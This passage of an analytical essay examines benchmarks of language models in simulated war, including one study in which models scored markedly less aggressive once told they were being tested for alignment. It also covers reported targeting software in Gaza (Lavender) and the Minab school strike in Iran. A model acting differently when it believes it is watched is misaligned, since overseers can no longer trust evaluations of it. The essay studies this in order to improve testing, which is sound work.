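The models could choose only from the menu, and Drinkall acknowledges that making half of its options strikes may have encouraged aggression. The paper doesn't calculate how many civilian strikes random choices would produce, but the menu allows an estimate. Six countries with three actions each over 14 turns make up to 252 choices. If they chose at random from the 29 actions other than messages, about 43 of those choices would be civilian strikes. Even Llama 3.1 ordered fewer than four. The models clearly avoided civilian targets, but not reliably enough to be trusted to choose targets.

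The models were also told which targets were civilian. The menu described the strike on a refugee camp, for example, as "causing extensive civilian harm". So the benchmark tests whether a model will choose a forbidden target that has been identified for it, not whether it can recognise one from a blurred image and conflicting reports. A model with a perfect score could still fail to distinguish civilian from military targets in practice.

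The casualty values are rough. For each type of target, Drinkall searched a database of armed conflicts for the three deadliest suitable events between 2015 and 2024 and averaged the deaths, so the values are closer to a worst case than an expected toll. Hospitals have a value of 210 because one event killed 471 people, while the median of the three is 100. One event in Congo, which killed ten people, counts towards the values for both ports and telecom hubs. The paper's lists of civilian targets are also inconsistent. One has a commercial airport where the others have a school, and the value for a refugee camp is 86 in one place and 64 in another. Drinkall says that the values are useful only for comparing models, and even that depends on them being right relative to one another.

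Taking the mean can also make a country look more restrained when it carries out extra attacks. A country that bombs one railway station (30 deaths) has a mean SNCV of 30. If it then bombs four bridges (5 deaths each), the total rises to 50 but the mean falls to 10. Using a total per simulation would avoid this.

The benchmark gives military targets no casualty value. A model that attacked only command bunkers would have a CTR and a DTR of zero, even if every bunker were under a block of flats. Its attacks would pass the test for distinction but could still be disproportionate. They might also break a third rule, which requires attackers to take all feasible precautions to spare civilians. The benchmark can't test precautions because its menu has no option to give a warning, use a smaller bomb or wait until people have left. A low civilian target rate therefore rules out one kind of unlawful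 attack but doesn't show that the remaining attacks were lawful.

Drinkall does not claim to measure LLMs against "objectively correct responses", because decisions in war rarely have a single right answer. Nor does he claim to cover every risk or to predict how models adapted for military use would behave, though he thinks it plausible that the same tendencies would survive military retraining, because biases are hard to remove. That is possible, but retraining could also make a model more aggressive, and fielded software comes with no-strike lists, sensor data and legal advisers that the simulation leaves out. He also points out that software cannot break the law of war, which binds only people, and that the study has no human baseline. Without one, we cannot tell whether officers playing the same game would have ordered more civilian strikes or fewer.

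### Later benchmarks

No one seems to have rerun Drinkall's simulation on newer models, but Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a later generation in *WARBENCH*. They wrote 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, removed the names, and asked nine models what to do. Many scenarios contain a legal obstacle, such as human shields or a military target beside a protected building. A model's compliance score is the share of these obstacles it handled lawfully.

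Claude Opus 4.6 scored 92.0%, GPT-5.4 Pro 88.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 85.0%. Three small models that could run on a laptop scored between 31.0% and 38.5%. Compressing the small models to save memory made them far worse, and one fell from 31.0% to 7.5%. This matters for drones and other equipment with limited computing power, because testing the original model is a poor way to predict how the compressed copy used in the field will perform.

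Disproportionate force was the most common violation, at 38% of the total. To score it, three experts in military law turned proportionality into a checklist based on past cases. The checklist makes the test repeatable, but it uses the experts' judgment in place of the missing number, so this part of the rule test is really an agreement test. Three language models, GPT-5.4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2, then applied the checklists and decided by majority vote. They were also among the nine models under test, and finished second, first and fourth respectively. The checklists leave less room for favouritism, but judges from outside the nine would have been better.

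Li and colleagues also counted how often each model mentioned the legal obstacle before deciding. Models that mentioned more obstacles complied more often, and the researchers conclude that most violations come from failing to identify the legal obstacle rather than from disregarding it. However, all nine models complied slightly more often than they mentioned the obstacle. If the two scores cover the same obstacles, some lawful answers were correct by chance. DARPA's test ports are meant to detect such cases.

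Models may also answer differently when they are told what a test is for. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, how willing they were to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100. He varied the chance of success, public support, civilian and military deaths, and the economic cost. The average answer was 20.7. When he added the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values", the average fell to 7.3, and scores fell for every model.

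The sentence also changed which factor mattered most to the models' answers. Without it, this was the chance of success for 17 of the 20 models, whereas with it, civilian deaths mattered most for 12. The change came mainly from the models giving less weight to success and public support. The weight they gave to civilian deaths did not clearly increase overall.

Chupilkin studied the decision to start a war, so the effect may be larger or smaller when models choose targets. But the same problem could affect any benchmark that looks like an ethics test. Drinkall told the models to treat their decisions as if real lives depended on them, then mentioned that the resources were simulated. Chupilkin recommends running evaluations both with and without obvious signs of a test. For a targeting benchmark, this would mean giving a model the same strike decision once as an ethics question and once as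 a routine order during a long shift, and checking whether it picks the same target.

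## Targeting software in Gaza and Iran: what can be learned after a strike

In the simulated war, Drinkall labelled the civilian targets for the language models. Real armies have to find out which targets are civilian, and some use software to help. The Israeli military reportedly used a tool called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants, and American forces used the Maven Smart System to prepare their strikes on Iran.

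Both are decision-support systems, which organise or rank information while a human formally decides whether to attack. There is no public evidence that either contains a predictive moral model. They help answer factual questions, such as whether a man belongs to an armed group or whether a building is a barracks, but the answers don't settle whether an attack is acceptable. People made the moral choices when they picked the data, set the score at which someone became a target, and decided how many targets to strike in a day and how long to spend reviewing each one.

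### How Lavender reportedly worked

The main account of Lavender is +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation with the Israeli news site Local Call. It relies on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war that followed the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023. The two outlets shared the officers' accounts with the Guardian, as Fortune (2024) notes, so the Guardian's coverage isn't independent confirmation.

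According to the officers, Lavender rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. Human Rights Watch (2024) infers the probable method from a 2023 presentation by the head of data science at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence division. The software starts with people whom analysts have already linked to an armed group, learns what their data have in common, and then searches the rest of the population for people who resemble them. A book by the unit's commander suggests some signs it might use, such as sharing a chat group with a known militant or often changing phones or addresses, which civilians in a war zone also do.

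The choice of training examples affected whom Lavender flagged. One source who had worked with Lavender's data scientists said the data scientists used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers in the training data. Software trained on those workers' phone records is more likely to flag other civil defence workers.

The rating threshold mattered just as much. A senior officer, whom +972 Magazine calls B., said that on days without enough targets, officers attacked people with lower ratings. At times they also defined a Hamas operative more broadly, and the software then flagged police officers and civil defence staff. He said it marked 37,000 people at its peak.

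About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked and found that it was right about 90% of them. According to the officers, the army then approved its sweeping use. B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each junior target, checking only that the target was a man. This check would catch a woman marked by mistake, but not a man marked by mistake, such as a nurse or a militant's brother.

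Reviewing 37,000 people at 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks for one officer. At half an hour each, it would take 50 officers about nine weeks. A proper review was therefore possible, but it would have slowed the bombing. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, suggests that reviews were hurried because of fatigue, pressure to produce targets, and automation bias, which is excessive trust in a machine's output.

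Two of the officers described another setting, a limit of 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. The law of proportionality specifies no such number, but this limit applied to every strike on a junior militant, regardless of what he was doing or how much his death would achieve. B. said the limit fell to five after a week, which made it difficult to attack when a whole family was at home, and that the army then raised it again.

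### What a 10% error rate would mean

If Lavender was wrong about 10% of the 37,000 people, it wrongly marked about 3,700. A sample of several hundred can estimate the error rate fairly precisely. With 300 people, for example, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 6.6% to 13.4%, or roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people. It is much less certain what the check measured.

The check was an agreement test that used intelligence staff's judgments as the ground truth. If the staff worked from the same phone records as the software, they could easily have repeated its mistakes. +972 Magazine's reporting is also unclear about what they counted as correct. One passage says they checked for affiliation with Hamas, and another says the remaining 10% weren't members of the group's military wing. Hamas also ran Gaza's government, so a ministry clerk could be affiliated with Hamas and still be a civilian.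 If the staff counted such people as correct, more than 10% of those marked were not lawful targets.

Lowering the threshold would probably also have raised the error rate. Suppose that 20,000 people scored above the original threshold and 10% of them were civilians. The army then lowers the threshold and adds 17,000 people with weaker evidence against them, of whom 30% are civilians. The number of civilians on the list rises from 2,000 to 7,100, or 19% of the total. Officers who remember the original check would still believe the software is 90% accurate.

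Even a correct rating could lead to the wrong person's death. B. said most of Lavender's mistakes happened because a militant had given his phone to a son, an older brother or someone else. The military then tracked the phone to a house and bombed whoever had it. Checking the names on the list might not catch this error, because the name could be right.

The error rate also excludes everyone killed alongside the target. Suppose that 100 strikes each killed the marked man and four relatives who were not militants, and that Lavender was wrong about ten of the marked men. The error rate would be 10%, but 410 of the 500 people killed would not have been militants.

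Nobody outside the military can check any of this, because the sample, the scoring criteria and the thresholds are secret. It is also not known how many of the 37,000 people the army attacked. The officers' accounts conflict. One said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only for the first week or two, but others said the army approved Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war and expanded the targeting later.

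B. defended the software by saying he trusted it more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago". His argument resembles the case for ventilator scores, which apply the same rule to everyone, and it could be right if grieving analysts would have made more mistakes. But according to the officers, before the war Israel hadn't routinely tracked junior militants and had reserved strikes on family homes for senior commanders. Without Lavender, many of the people it marked would probably never have become targets, so a fair evaluation would have to compare its use with making no attack, as well as with choosing targets by hand.

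### The Israeli military's denial

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject the officers' account. In a statement first published in June 2024 and updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) describes Lavender as a database that organises and cross-references existing intelligence. The IDF says an entry in it can't be the sole basis for treating someone as a target. A trained analyst must identify each target and an authorised intelligence officer must approve it, and a commander then decides whether to strike. The IDF also says its procedures require a separate assessment of civilian harm for every strike, which would rule out a fixed limit of 15 or 20.

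In its reply to the Guardian, the IDF said it has no AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". This seems to contradict the 2023 presentation, in which an IDF officer described using machine learning "for finding new terrorists". Human Rights Watch believes the tool in the presentation was either Lavender or another built on the same technology. Even if the tool wasn't Lavender, the denial would be wrong unless the IDF had stopped using it.

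There is less evidence about how officers used Lavender. The IDF has described its rules, and six officers told +972 Magazine what they did in practice. Both accounts could be accurate, because a tired officer with dozens of names to approve may skip an independent check that the rules require. The six officers may also not be typical of everyone who used the software. Human Rights Watch said it couldn't document when and where the military used these tools, or how far it combined them with other intelligence.

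The IDF told the Washington Post that its tools had, if anything, "minimised collateral damage and raised the accuracy of the human-led process", according to the NZ Herald. The military has the records to test this claim about outcomes, but its updated statement doesn't give an error rate, the number of people marked or the average review time.

### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School in the southern Iranian town of Minab. Most of what is publicly known about the planning comes from unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation, who spoke to Bloomberg. Their account appears in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*.

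The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. Satellite images show that by 2017 walls separated the school from the base and it had its own entrances. An image from 2018 shows painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. American intelligence still classified the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility when the war began, nine years after the separation. Officers at Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, used this outdated information to create the strike's coordinates, according to New York Times reporting cited in Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026).

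Bloomberg reported that at least one analyst noticed the change and recorded it in 2019, but in a system that wasn't connected to the main database that informs targeting, so the error persisted. A test of how well analysts interpret satellite images would have missed this problem, because this analyst interpreted the image correctly.

The officials said the Trump administration's demand for an overwhelming assault left less time to finalise targets. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. In past conflicts, staff took hours to list proposed targets and assess how well they fitted an operation's aims. The officials said Maven, which combines more than 150 sources of data, helped cut much of this work to several minutes. They didn't say how long anyone spent on Minab, and the site still had to pass later stages of review.

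No civilian-harm specialist reviewed the target. These specialists map a target's civilian surroundings, estimate how many people might be there and suggest less dangerous ways to attack. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had dismantled most of their units, and Central Command's team had fallen from ten people to one. Commanders had also decided not to involve the group in the planning. Its review was optional, though it had become routine in recent years. Officials said it was unclear whether a review would have raised doubts about the site. It might well have, because the specialists look for places like schools, and this school had its own website, according to Stewart and Ali (2026) in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*.

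Reported death tolls vary. The Los Angeles Times reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. Press TV's *Pentagon delays standard intelligence review into Minab school massacre* (2026) gives the Iranian state broadcaster's figure of 168. Iranian authorities told the New York Times that at least 175 people had died, and Stewart and Ali report an Iranian figure of more than 175 children and teachers. ARY News' *Pentagon initial report holds US military responsible for Iran school attack* (2026) gives the highest count, 168 students and 14 teachers, but ARY News may have mistaken the total of 168 for the number of students. Human Rights Watch matched some names on casualty lists with details on body bags and caskets, which confirms some of the deaths but not the total.

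### How far was Maven to blame?

The officials told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. It isn't clear why they expected this. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it isn't responsible for the data in the system or for spotting flaws in the intelligence. It also said that nothing showed its software had caused the mistake.

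Both sides could be right, because Maven may have worked as its contract required while the people using it believed it did more. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts said the government is mainly responsible for data quality, but that staff often understand such tools differently from what the contract says. Each side could then assume that the other had checked the age of the record.

In its reply, Palantir didn't say whether Maven should have included such a check. After the strike, the company added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. An unnamed person familiar with the work said it had already caught some anomalies. That suggests a check was feasible, though not that it would have saved the school. If the 2019 note was still in an unconnected system, the feature couldn't have read it and would have had to detect that the record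 was old or contradicted by newer images.

The strike might also have happened without Maven. The wrong classification was in the intelligence database before anyone entered the site into the software, and armies made similar mistakes long before AI. In 1991, American forces mistakenly bombed a shelter in Iraq and killed more than 400 civilians. Staff with hours to prepare the Minab target might have checked a recent image, or they might still have trusted the database. According to the published account, the site went into Maven with other possible targets and came out among those recommended for the first day, but the account doesn't show whether Maven or a person ranked the school highly.

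UN investigators reached a legal conclusion that doesn't depend on the answer, because the duty to verify a target applies whether staff use software or paper maps. They found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. They said American forces had failed to do everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". The report isn't binding, and "reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would require.

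The White House dismissed the finding. Its spokeswoman said the UN Human Rights Council had "accomplished nothing for human rights", according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, had told Congress in May that the school was on an active cruise missile base. Human Rights Watch had said in March that nobody had produced evidence of a military objective in or near the school grounds. A base next door could explain why planners were interested in the area, but it wouldn't make the school itself a lawful target.

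Over-reliance could still matter when deciding who is to blame. Human Rights Watch explains that a serious violation is a war crime if the person responsible acted deliberately or recklessly. An officer who was taught in training that Maven checks for outdated records would have made a more understandable mistake than one who knew nobody had checked. The Pentagon's investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike, so they may know which is closer to the truth.

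### The unreleased report

The Pentagon has not published the findings of the investigation it began in March 2026, though officials told Bloomberg that the report had been nearly complete for months. More than two dozen senators demanded an unclassified version in July. A separate intelligence review was also delayed that month, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which cites CNN.

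Unnamed sources said in October that senior officials planned to hold the report until at least after the November midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. There was still no sign of its release by early December.

A defence bill in the House of Representatives would require the Pentagon to give the report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it. That might not achieve much on its own, because the Pentagon could delay the deadline by still calling the investigation ongoing, as it did in October, and a report to a committee isn't necessarily public. The Senate's draft bill also seeks to force the release of this report and others on civilian harm.

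### What an evaluator would need

An outsider evaluating targeting software would need records from before the strikes as well as evidence of what happened afterwards. As the IDF pointed out to the Guardian, a strike's results don't show whether it was proportionate.

| Evidence needed | Lavender in Gaza | American strikes on Iran |
|---|---|---|
| Full target list | Secret. Officers report a peak of 37,000 people, and the IDF denies that it was a list of confirmed targets | Secret. Officials report more than 1,000 targets hit in 24 hours |
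| Targets that reviewers rejected | Not public | Not public |
| Error rates by type | One unverified overall figure, about 10% | Some individual errors, including Minab, but no overall rate in the published accounts |
| Time per review | About 20 seconds, according to one officer | Several minutes for much of the work on target lists, but no time per target |
| Comparison with planning without the software | Not public. The IDF claims better accuracy but gives no figures | Not public. Officials compare preparation times but not errors |

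An evaluator needs the full list of targets because the publicly known mistakes are not a representative sample. The strike in Minab became widely known because many children died there. If planners mistook an empty warehouse for an arms store, people outside the military may never find out. The evaluator should therefore pick targets at random from the full list and establish what each one was.

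Checking after a strike whether the target was correctly identified is much easier for buildings than for people. Anyone with recent satellite images could see that the Minab site had become a school. Membership of an armed group is often secret, and investigators may not be able to establish it even after the person is dead. An evaluator of Lavender would have to report some cases as unresolved instead of counting them as correct.

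A single error rate can also mislead. Suppose Gaza had 2.3 million people, 40,000 of them militants, and Lavender marked 37,000 people, 10% of them wrongly. It would have marked 3,700 civilians and missed 6,700 militants. Its error rate could then be given as 10% of the people it marked, 17% of militants missed, or 0.16% of civilians wrongly marked. A military could truthfully claim that its software had left more than 99.8% of civilians unmarked. The evaluator would also need to separate errors by cause, since a better database would fix errors caused by outdated building records but not those caused by phones that have changed hands.

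The number of targets that reviewers reject can show whether human review makes a difference. If they reject 200 of every 1,000 suggestions, they are clearly not approving everything automatically. Rejecting only two could mean that the software is excellent or that reviewers aren't checking its suggestions. An evaluator could find out which by planting test cases. In an exercise, reviewers might receive 50 schools and clinics with old military labels, mixed in with genuine targets. If they caught 45 when working from the raw intelligence but only 30 when the same sites arrived through Maven, that would be direct evidence that they relied too much on the software. Repeating the exercise with less time per target would show how much of the problem was due to speed.

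A comparison of targeting with and without the software has to count the number of mistakes as well as the error rate. If planners working by hand approve 200 targets a day and get 1% wrong, they make two mistakes a day. If planners using software approve 1,000 a day and get 0.5% wrong, they make five, even though the error rate has halved. Whether that is an improvement depends partly on whether the 800 additional strikes were worth making, which accuracy tests don't measure.

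Militaries have good reasons to keep some targeting information secret. A target list reveals what an army knows, and publishing the signs that raise a person's Lavender rating would help militants avoid them. The case for secrecy is much weaker for error totals, average review times or the results of an exercise with schools planted among the targets. Cleared inspectors from outside the chain of command could check the underlying records and publish only the summary figures.

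In August, however, Terrill (2026) reported in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* that the Pentagon was ending its public reports on weapons testing and cutting the independent office responsible for the tests. The Pentagon says the cuts will save money, but critics warn that they could lead to costly mistakes.
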